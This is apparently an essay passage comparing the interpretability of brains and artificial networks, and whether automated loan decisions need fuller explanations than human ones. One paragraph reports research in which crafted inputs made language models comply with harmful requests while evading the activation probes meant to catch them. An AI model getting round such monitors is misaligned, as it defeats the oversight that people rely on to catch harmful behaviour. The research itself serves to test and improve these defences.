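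With present methods, an engineer might show that a loan network represents an applicant's neighbourhood and that changing this representation changes the score. That would be strong evidence that the neighbourhood affected the decision, but it would not show whether the network treats the neighbourhood as evidence about repayment or has the goal of excluding people who live there. A reason combines a belief with a goal, and researchers cannot yet use probes to find the goal.

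## Whether brains are easier to read than artificial networks, from 2002

An engineer's record of a loan network is more complete than any record of the credit officer's brain. One way to check whether data is the main thing neuroscientists lack is to try biologists' methods on machines that people already understand.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts if they knew only that it was a box that should play music. He studied how cells destroy themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject but seemed to understand it less and less.

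In his story, the biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long extendable rod, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that work without the rod but need a piece of graphite. After a long controversy, someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (Anyone who knows old radios will suspect two aerials and a waveband switch.)

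Eventually the biologists list every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part, which lets them replace a part that has burnt out. But they can't repair a radio whose parts are out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. A trained repairman could, because a circuit diagram gives the value of each part, and engineers recognise common groups of parts such as amplifiers. Lazebnik concluded that biologists needed a precise, quantitative language more than they needed further experiments.

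Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, followed the radio thought experiment with a real experiment on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour.

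They damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. About 1,560 of these lesions stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some cells were specialized for Donkey Kong.

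No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. Transistors form small circuits that do things such as add two digits, and the games use these circuits in different combinations. Suppose only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up. Damage to a transistor needed for that instruction would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other games, but it would also stop any other program that used the instruction. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed but gave a false impression of what those transistors did. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, which is hardly ever possible with a brain.

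Other standard methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched at rates that followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly found that the chip's registers, its small internal memories, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In Pitfall, however, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of these methods revealed the basic cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

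Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a processor, since it evolved, is partly random, and can often compensate for damage. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip. The study is good evidence that complete data is not enough without better methods or theories. It doesn't show whether brains are harder to understand than artificial neural networks, which Jonas and Kording also described as largely opaque.

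*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing the tools on these networks instead of on a chip. Their units are more like neurons than transistors are, and researchers can observe and change everything in them. Researchers can analyse a network, form a hypothesis about how it does its task, and try to refute the hypothesis with a new experiment. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows the answer beforehand, because someone who already knows how a chip works may be guided by that knowledge and wrongly credit the method.

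Neuroscientists have begun to do this, as The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes, and some of their assumptions have not held up. They had long taken a cell's strong response to one kind of stimulus as a sign that the cell is important for processing it. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity has turned out to matter much less for performance, and highly selective units sometimes go with worse performance. Some people think artificial networks are too tangled for anyone to understand, and Lindsay asks why the brain would then be any different.

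### The case for brains and the case for matrices

In 2021, an interpretability researcher argued on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI, that brains are less tangled than artificial networks of similar size and easier to interpret. The argument starts with a thought experiment in which aliens give us a set of AI systems that we can't pause, copy or rerun. We have 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits inside. Hardly anyone would expect us to find the systems' reward signals. But in the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will work to receive an electric current in certain parts of their brains, and Robert Heath reported similar effects in people in 1963.

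The researcher suggested several reasons for this success. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a neuron whose response depends on whether a tree is in view works best with input from a single cell that responds to trees. Activity uses energy, which favours keeping each computation in a small area. Regions also specialise, which gives researchers some idea of what to look for in each one.

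*Dropout*, a training method that switches off units at random, might make artificial networks harder to read. If it switches off 10 per cent of units, a network that stores a concept in one unit loses it one time in ten. A network that stores copies in three units loses all of them only one time in a thousand (0.1³), so training favours spreading concepts across units.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, posted on the same forum in 2023, defends the opposite view. The title refers to the large blocks of numbers that make up a trained network. The essay's argument has three steps:

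1. Every generally intelligent system we know of, animal or artificial, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units. People spent decades on other designs without success, so there may be no simpler alternative.
2. Among systems of this kind, digital networks are the easiest to study. Their units update in step, and anyone with the file can read every connection. Neurons fire at their own times, and measuring even one synapse can be a major undertaking.
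3. The remaining difficulty comes mostly from the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing has to represent much of what people write about, and any other model that did this equally well would also be hard to understand.

A reader who had spent years studying the brain agreed that this was true of individual connections, but replied that brains are easier to understand as whole systems. The substantia nigra, a small region that helps control movement, is in much the same place and does much the same job in everyone, and in other species too. Functions also can't easily move between regions. Someone with electrodes in her brain might learn to feel less fear, but she could not feel the same fear while hiding the activity in a different region. Training, by contrast, can put a function almost anywhere in an artificial network.

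The reward experiments are the weakest part of the case for brains. They show that stimulating the right place in a brain can influence behaviour, but researchers can do similar things to artificial networks. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* mentions a maze-solving network whose goals researchers could redirect by changing a single activation. Researchers can also know where to apply a current without knowing what it does. Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists later argued that the current can make an animal want more stimulation without making the animal enjoy it.

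The argument from dropout also looks weaker now, because many later language models trained without dropout still have units that respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

The argument from energy has gained support. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple biological facts, including that energy is limited and that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, greatly restrict how a brain can arrange information. Artificial networks trained on a suitable task under the same limits can predict the responses of single neurons.

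A small calculation shows how such limits can make neurons easier to read. Suppose that two neurons have to carry two unrelated quantities, *x* and *y*, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the energy cost is the square of the firing rate. If one neuron fires at rate *x* and the other at rate *y*, the average cost is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. They could instead carry the mixtures

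(*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2

If rates could be negative, the total here would also be 0.67. But the right-hand mixture can fall to −0.71, so that neuron would have to add 0.71 to its rate at all times, raising the total to about 1.17. The total is lower when each neuron carries one quantity, which is also easier for a researcher to read.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small, sparsely connected language models, with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. The circuits that carried out simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, although the sparse models needed far more computation to train. This is some evidence for the 2021 argument's claim about sparse connections, and it also shows that an artificial network can have them.

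### What a wiring diagram predicts

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but wiring alone isn't enough to explain even its nervous system of 302 neurons. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Signals often spread differently than predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to.

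The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, presented a complete map of one female fly's brain, assembled from electron microscope images. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, the map contains 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections above a minimum strength. Each neuron therefore sends connections of that strength to about 19 others on average. That is only about one in 7,200 of the possible connections, so the 2021 argument was right that real brains are sparsely wired.

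Researchers have predicted more from this map than from the worm's. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, also from 2024, describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons, based on their wiring and the chemical signal each one is predicted to use. Each simulated spike affects the cells downstream in proportion to the strength of the connection. Real neurons are far more complicated, but the model correctly predicted many of the cells that respond to sugar and the cells a fly needs to extend its feeding tube.

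Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with an assumption about its purpose. They built a network with the same connections and trained it to detect motion in films, letting the training set the cell properties they didn't know. The network's units came to respond much as the corresponding cells do in real flies. Marr would probably have approved of using what the system had to compute to fill in what the anatomy left out.

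A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system followed in 2026. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Programmers soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in one music game had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

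The company Eon Systems also claims to have connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had released code for a brain model based on the 2024 work, but not for the new part, the link to the body.

By late 2026, a fly's wiring diagram supports good predictions about some of its reflexes. The equivalent information about an artificial network, its weights and design, is enough to reproduce everything it does. But even an exact simulation of a brain would not explain how it works, just as Jonas and Kording's simulation did not explain the chip.

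### Whether each task has its place

The neuroscientist on LessWrong defended the view that brains are collections of regions, and a large experiment has now tested how far tasks stay within them. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscientists at many institutions, published a map based on recordings from more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. All the mice did the same task, turning a small wheel to move a striped patch from one side of a screen to the centre. The patch was sometimes too faint to see, but it appeared more often on one side for a while and then on the other, so a mouse could still do better than chance by remembering where the patch had recently appeared.

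Signals about the patch appeared first in known visual areas, as expected if brain regions are specialised, and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, as did responses to the reward. Many areas, including some that handle early stages of vision, also carried information about which side was more likely.

The wide spread of the signals may exaggerate how many areas took part in the decision. A region can carry a signal without using it, a problem that also affects probes of artificial networks, and some of the activity may reflect changes in the mouse's posture and alertness as it prepares to move. But the map makes it unlikely that researchers could find the credit officer's reason by recording from a single "decision area". They could more easily find the areas that respond to the print on the page.

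Brains do have the advantage of being similar to one another. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the map of the female fly's brain with a partial map of another fly's and matched 3,166 cell types. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections were mostly stable, but connection strengths were surprisingly variable. Findings about one fly therefore apply quite well to another, at least above the level of single synapses.

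Two artificial networks can be more alike than any two flies, or much less alike. Copies of a network are identical, but when Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 language models that differed only in the random numbers they started from, just 1 to 5 per cent of the units behaved similarly in all of them.

### Moving a function out of reach

If a mind can easily rearrange how it does something, an observer who has learned to read it may have to relearn how. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista and colleagues tested how far monkeys could rearrange their brain activity. They recorded from about 90 sites in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, and used a *brain-computer interface* to turn the activity into cursor movements on a screen. Once a monkey could control the cursor, the researchers changed the rule that linked its brain activity to the cursor.

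Some changes were much harder for the monkeys than others. Suppose the activity of two neurons normally rises and falls together. If the cursor used to move right when both rose and now moves left, a monkey only has to use a familiar pattern for a different purpose. But if the cursor moves when one rises and the other falls, the monkey needs a pattern its brain hardly ever produces. In the real experiment, which involved patterns across all the recorded sites, the monkeys generally adapted within hours to rules that used their existing patterns and mostly failed to learn the others in that time. In a later study, they produced new patterns after days of gradual training.

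The order of the patterns seems even harder to change. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2025 that monkeys couldn't reverse a natural sequence of neural activity, even though they could see the effect of their efforts on a screen and would have earned a reward for succeeding. These experiments support the claim that an adult brain can't freely change its activity to avoid an observer, at least in the motor cortex and over hours or days.

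Early in life, brain functions can move to distant areas. Elissa Newport and colleagues studied young people who had lost much of the left hemisphere's language area to a stroke around birth. These people had developed language in the right hemisphere instead, in areas that mirrored the usual ones.

Codes can also change without any damage or effort to change them, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded from the smell-processing cortex of mice for several weeks. A classifier they trained to identify smells from the cells' responses on one day did hardly better than chance on the same smells 32 days later. Activity in other parts of the brain is steadier. Juan Gallego and colleagues found that when monkeys made familiar movements, the overall pattern of activity in the motor cortex stayed similar for up to two years, even as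 the recorded neurons changed. A region's function can apparently stay the same while the roles of its individual cells change.

The way an artificial network encodes information does not drift unless someone changes its weights, but people can deliberately make it misleading. Luke Bailey and colleagues looked for inputs that would make language models comply with harmful requests while evading probes that monitored the models' activations. In some tests, the probes went from catching 100 per cent of harmful cases to catching none, while the attacks still worked 90 per cent of the time.

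This comparison is unfair, even though it seems to confirm that a network can hide activity in a way that a person can't. The attackers could calculate exactly how each small change to the input would affect both the output and the probe, while the monkeys had only the cursor to guide them. Nobody can do such calculations on a living brain. If someone could, a person's fear might be easier to disguise than it now seems.

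### Reading words from the brain

Brain decoders are the most impressive evidence that people can read the contents of a brain. In 2024, Nicholas Card, Sergey Stavisky and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tried to speak, a computer with a vocabulary of 125,000 words turned his neural activity into text, with about 97 per cent of the words correct.

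That system read attempts to speak. A year later, Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with similar implants only imagined saying. At best, the decoder got about three in four words right. It sometimes also picked up words nobody had asked them to imagine, such as numbers while a person silently counted shapes on a screen. To protect privacy, the researchers trained one decoder to stay off until the user imagined a password.

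Researchers can also decode people's thoughts without surgery, though less precisely. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three people listen to stories in a brain scanner for about 16 hours each. A language model then generated possible wordings, and the decoder kept those that best matched the scans. The output usually gave the gist of a story but not its exact words. A decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another, and people could disrupt the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. By 2025, Tang and Huth could adapt an existing decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans, but that person still had to lie motionless and pay attention.

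All these people agreed to the recordings, and the decoders needed many examples in which researchers knew what the person was hearing or trying to say. Researchers can record a language model's activations millions of times without its cooperation. Decoders are also of limited use for identifying reasons. A future decoder might detect the words "too much debt" going through the officer's mind, but it would not show whether she refused the loan because of them.

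### Five features on two units

Artificial networks are hard to read in their own way, because many units respond to several unrelated things, while researchers would like each to stand for one. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes the result as many sharp features occupying the same space rather than a single blurred picture.

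Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2022 with networks small enough to draw. In one of them, five features share two units. If the activations of the two units are the coordinates of a point on a page, each feature is an arrow from the centre, and the five arrows are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. With the first arrow pointing to the right, the arrows are:

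| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read how strongly a feature is present, we multiply each unit's activation by the matching number in the table and add the results. When only A is fully on, the activations are (1, 0). A then reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. The network can treat negative readings as zero and subtract a little from the rest to remove the false 0.31s. Unit 1 alone would not show which feature is present, since A, B and E all raise it.

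The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. If A and C are both fully on, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). The readings for A and C are then only 0.19 each, while the reading for B is 0.62, even though B is absent. If such mistakes are rare enough, a network can tolerate them in exchange for representing many more features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for undoing this overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the activations **x** of the first from a long list of features, with as few active at once as possible. In a common version, training minimises

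‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₘ)

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version, each *a* is the strength of one feature and is never negative, and *λ* sets how heavily the total strength counts. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from a model called Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. This raised hopes of a complete dictionary of a model's concepts.

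The pentagon shows why such a dictionary might be wrong even if it rebuilds the activations perfectly. The point (0.19, 0.59) is the sum of A and C at full strength, which gives a total strength of 2. It is also B alone at strength 0.62. An autoencoder that minimises total strength will represent the point as B, although A and C produced the activations.

Tests on real models have been disappointing. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests using features from sparse autoencoders. Ordinary probes did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave the work lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders from different random starts on the same activations, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If the features were simply the concepts the model uses, the random start should matter much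 less.

Work on sparse autoencoders has continued, and Google DeepMind itself released a large new set of these tools for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. On the evidence up to 2026, sparse autoencoders can suggest what a model might be representing, which researchers then have to test by intervention, but they have not supplied a complete dictionary of a model's representations.

Brains seem to share the underlying problem. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues showed that many neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, respond to mixtures of different aspects of a task. Researchers can't apply a sparse autoencoder to all the neurons in such an area because they can't record them all.

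### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that it is a mistake to call these networks opaque, because we designed and built them and so know how they work. We know what they are for and that training makes them approximate a function from inputs to outputs. Experts can't always predict what a network will do, but the same is true of some pendulums, and nobody concludes that pendulums are beyond understanding. Guest and colleagues suspect that calling networks black boxes helps to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

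They also ask what should change when there are thousands of units, if we already understand one. A small example gives an answer. Suppose that an applicant states on two forms whether he has a job, and the bank wants to flag files in which the forms disagree. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single unit that flags a file when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero would have to satisfy four conditions:

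- Only the first form says yes: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- Only the second form says yes: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- Neither says yes: *b* ≤ 0
- Both say yes: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the top two inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the bottom two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so no single unit can compute whether the forms disagree, but three units can. The first computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. The second computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, but gives 0 if the result is negative. The third subtracts twice the second result from the first, which gives 1 when the forms disagree and 0 when they agree.

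Someone could understand each of these units perfectly and still need to work out that together they compare two forms. This takes a minute with three units, but nobody can do it by inspection with billions. The bank's regulator wants to know which procedure the training produced. Guest and colleagues are right that a network's parts and purpose aren't mysterious, but knowing the design and the training data doesn't settle the regulator's question. Jonas and Kording also knew every transistor and connection in the chip, and their methods still failed to recover its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

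If the argument from design favours either side, it favours artificial networks, because nobody designed the brain, wrote down its learning rule or kept a record of everything it learned from.

### Holding access equal

The main differences so far are these:

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal state | A small sample of neurons, or averages over many | Every activation, for those who have the weights |
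| Wiring | Complete for the worm and the fly, with many cell properties missing | Complete, with exact strengths |
| Intervention | Lesions, drugs, currents and light, with limited precision | Any weight or activation, and easy to undo |
| Repeatable runs | Never from exactly the same state | The same run again with one thing changed |
| Sameness across individuals | Similar regions and cell types, variable connection strengths | Identical copies, but few matching units in networks trained separately |
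| Stability of codes | Some cells' responses drift within weeks, while some overall patterns last for years | Fixed until someone changes the weights |

A developer with the weights has a large advantage in the first four rows, but only because of better access. Brains could still be *inherently* more transparent, meaning easier to understand given the same access.

A fair test would pair an animal with an artificial network that does the same task about equally well. One team would study the animal and another the network, with equal numbers of recording sites, interventions and repeated trials, and equal background knowledge. Each team would then propose how its system does the task, and judges would score the proposals by how well they predicted the effects of new interventions. No one has done this with a mammal and a comparably capable network.

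People could dispute even the terms of the test, because one recorded neuron may not be equivalent to one recorded unit. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The result would also depend on the question. A team studying a brain might do better at finding where visual information arrives, and worse at finding which piece of evidence changed a particular decision.

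The best evidence that brains might be easier to read than artificial networks concerns their sparse wiring and limited energy, and engineers can build both into an artificial network. If such a network turned out to be as easy to read as a brain, the brain's advantage would come from those two constraints rather than from biology.

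## Whether machines owe fuller explanations than people, from 2018

A bank that refuses a loan has to give the applicant some explanation, even if nobody can decipher the loan officer's brain or the bank's neural network. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argued that a machine's decisions need the same sort of explanation as a person's, a statement of reasons. They thought that demanding more holds machines to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

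### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues were responding to proposals such as draft recommendations by the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, that overseers should be able to inspect the "logic and rules" inside an automated system if possible. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque. They rely on hunches and first impressions, often mistake their own motives, and invent reasons afterwards.
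2. We still accept their decisions if they give good reasons, stated in terms of what they believed and wanted. We don't ask them to describe the cognitive processes behind those reasons.
3. The same standard should apply to people and machines unless a relevant difference justifies another.
4. Automated systems can have explanations of the same kind.
5. We should therefore ask for explanations of that kind, and generally not for an account of a system's inner workings.

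For the first step, they rely on the sort of evidence psychologists have collected since Nisbett and Wilson. They also quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for an unshaven one. An officer influenced in this way would probably still say she had refused the loan because of the applicant's debts.

The second step draws on how people explain ordinary choices. Someone who spends months deciding whether to buy a house will usually explain the decision in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form, but with different rules about which reasons are acceptable. A person can decline to move to Auckland because she doesn't like it, but an official can't give a reason like that. In both cases, a longer or more technical explanation may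 leave the listener understanding less.

They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. The dispute is about what kind of explanation that should be.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a network refuses a loan to an applicant whose debt payments take up 55 per cent of his income. An explanation from Dennett's intentional stance might be that the system aims to avoid loans that borrowers won't repay, that it took the applicant's debts as a sign he would fall behind, and that it counted his ten years in the same job in his favour, but not enough to change the result. An explanation from the design stance would describe the network's layers, its training records, and how groups of units turn debts and income into a score.

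The explanation by reasons is more useful to the applicant, who can check the figure of 55 per cent, dispute it, or pay off some of his debts and apply again. The bank can give him this explanation without claiming that the network has a mind, but the explanation must fit what the network does. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) point out in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that Dennett lets us attribute a belief to a system only if this helps to predict its behaviour. Peters (2022) reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that Zerilli later adopted a similar test, under which explanations by reasons should predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and no worse than people's explanations predict their own decisions.

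Accurate prediction is not enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans:

| | Large debts | Small debts |
|---|---|---|
| From one poor neighbourhood | 160 | 40 |
| From elsewhere | 40 | 760 |

The network refuses all 200 people from the neighbourhood and nobody else. The bank tells applicants that it refuses people with large debts. This explanation correctly predicts 160 of the 200 refusals and 760 of the 800 approvals, or 92 per cent of the 1,000 decisions. It is still false, because debts make no difference to this network.

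The bank could discover this by resubmitting one of the refused applications with a different address and seeing the network approve it. An explanation by reasons should have to pass tests like this one.

### Comparing networks with idealised people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, agrees that critics often treat neural networks unfairly. He uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging a nonhuman's performance against an exaggerated picture of human performance. The idea comes from animal research. In some comparisons, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen, and sceptics overlooked how much this difference could help the children.

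Critics who complain that networks are opaque exaggerate people's ability to directly observe what caused their own decisions. Buckner thinks belief in this ability leads people to expect a single explanation to give both the causes of a decision and its justification.

He describes a system that gave reasons for a network's moves in the video game Frogger. Its developers had recorded what people said while playing and trained the system to match those remarks to similar moves by the network. They accepted that the features the system mentioned had no direct causal link to the features that produced the move. People still found these reasons more satisfying than more accurate alternatives, such as the network's numerical confidence in each move.

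Buckner also discusses a method for finding the image that most strongly activates a unit in a network. These images often look bizarre, like a cross between a pig and a snail. Researchers who applied a similar method to a neuron in a live monkey got images just as strange, though people have taken the network images as evidence that networks see the world in an alien way.

These comparisons support the claim that people are opaque too, but they don't show that people and machines should meet the same standard. Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines.

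### Why people seem easier to understand

Psychologists have tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked some participants about three decisions: a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, and a radiologist looking for joint disease in scans. Other participants read that an algorithm made the same decision. Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants, divided into four groups.

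Everyone rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half did so straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to reveal gaps in what people think they know. The average ratings were:

| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
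| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm assessing scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings by about two points for the human decision-makers and one point or less for most of the algorithms. The extra fall for humans was statistically significant but modest, accounting for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the experiments' other factors left unexplained.

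Bonezzi and colleagues think that this feeling of understanding comes from *projection*. People imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge does the same, but they are less willing to assume this about an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants then rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm before and after explaining it.

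Among people who had heard the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those who had heard it was hard, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, and the difference between these two drops could have been chance. So changing people's confidence in their own judgment changed how much they overestimated their understanding of the judge (a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation), but had little effect for the algorithm. People's ratings of how well they understood their own method also correlated more strongly with their initial ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

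In another experiment with 400 people, the fall was 1.06 points for a radiologist and 0.51 for an algorithm. When participants first had to write about how they differed from the decision-maker, the fall shrank to 0.36 for the radiologist but hardly changed for the algorithm. This is what we would expect if projection were the cause, since people project less onto those who seem unlike them.

The experiments are good evidence that people feel they understand human decisions better than they can explain them. The researchers measured confidence and did not check whether anyone's explanation was correct, so the experiments don't show that the feeling is entirely mistaken. According to simulation theory, imagining oneself in another person's place is a reasonable way to understand a similar mind. Even after explaining, people rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than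 their understanding of the algorithm, and they may have been right to. The participants also had no information about how either decision-maker worked, unlike an applicant whose bank has given him reasons.

We may ask more of machines partly because we are overconfident about people, but that alone would not make the demand unjustified.

### When reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should ask more of machines in two kinds of situation. Their example of the first is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle depended heavily on one sensor. The sensor failed and sent a false reading, so the system pushed the nose down.

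From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description omits what engineers most needed to know, that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh build a general argument on this case. Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is a reason to make important decisions as transparent as is reasonably practical. Explaining an algorithm's design is feasible more often than explaining a brain's, so by default we should expect more from algorithms. People also choose how algorithms work, which makes them more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's.

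One could reply that people malfunction too. Some neurological disorders make people shout obscenities, and we explain this by the disorder rather than by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree, but point out that we often can't give such explanations for people, because we don't know enough about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions.

The crash shows that somebody needs the design explanation, but not that everyone affected does. Suppose a software fault makes a bank's system record an applicant's income as zero. The explanation "the system took you to have no income" is what he needs, because he can then send the bank his payslips. The bank's engineers need to find the fault, and a regulator may need to know whether it affected other people. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore make a good case for the bank keeping a fuller account of its system than it gives each applicant.

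Reading a network's weights doesn't reveal its procedure, so the easiest extra demand for banks to meet is testing the network. For example, they can change the addresses on thousands of applications and see whether its decisions change.

In their other kind of situation, a system works properly, but its decisions may have no genuine explanation by reasons. A network might combine 300 details about each applicant in so many ways that no short description in terms of beliefs and goals predicts its decisions. By Dennett's own test, there would be no belief to report. The bank could invent a plausible reason, describe the network's design, or admit that it had no explanation the applicant could use.

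This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the double-standard argument, though how often it arises depends on the system. The bank could switch to a simpler model. Zerilli and colleagues note that simpler models tend to predict less accurately than deep networks, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they don't always. When a decision matters as much as a loan and the applicant has a right to contest it, it seems reasonable to accept some loss of accuracy to get a true explanation.

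### Reasons as commitments

Peters thinks the comparison between people and machines overlooks what people do after giving a reason. An officer who says she refused an applicant because of his debts has committed herself to that reason. If she approves someone with similar debts the next day, her colleagues can ask her to explain herself. People learn to expect this, so they tend to make their later decisions fit the reasons they gave. This is a form of the mindshaping that McGeer and Zawidzki describe.

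Peters finds support for this in the choice-blindness experiments, which others cite as evidence that people are opaque. When researchers later showed people the same two faces again, those who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it. In a study of political attitudes, researchers falsely attributed opinions to people, and the effects lasted longer in those who had given reasons for the opinion. Although these explanations were wrong about the past, they became better guides to what people would do next.

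Many explanations of automated decisions come from a program separate from the one that made the decision. One well-known example, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. It can list the factors that seem to have mattered most, such as sneezing and a headache for a diagnosis of flu. LIME does not influence the network. Peters argues that if it forced the network to follow its simple formula, the network would lose the accuracy that was the reason for using it.

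The network that refused everyone from one neighbourhood will go on refusing the 40 people there who have small debts, even if the bank's explanation program gives debt as the reason. An officer who had also refused them because of their neighbourhood, but gave debt as her reason, would start to approve them if she kept to that reason.

Peters accepts that nobody has compared how accurately the two sorts of explanation predict later decisions, but he argues that people would accuse each other of inconsistency far more often if stated reasons were unreliable. The argument is weak for loans, because each applicant usually sees only one decision. The midday dip in Baer and Schnall's study, for example, showed up only in an analysis of thousands of decisions.

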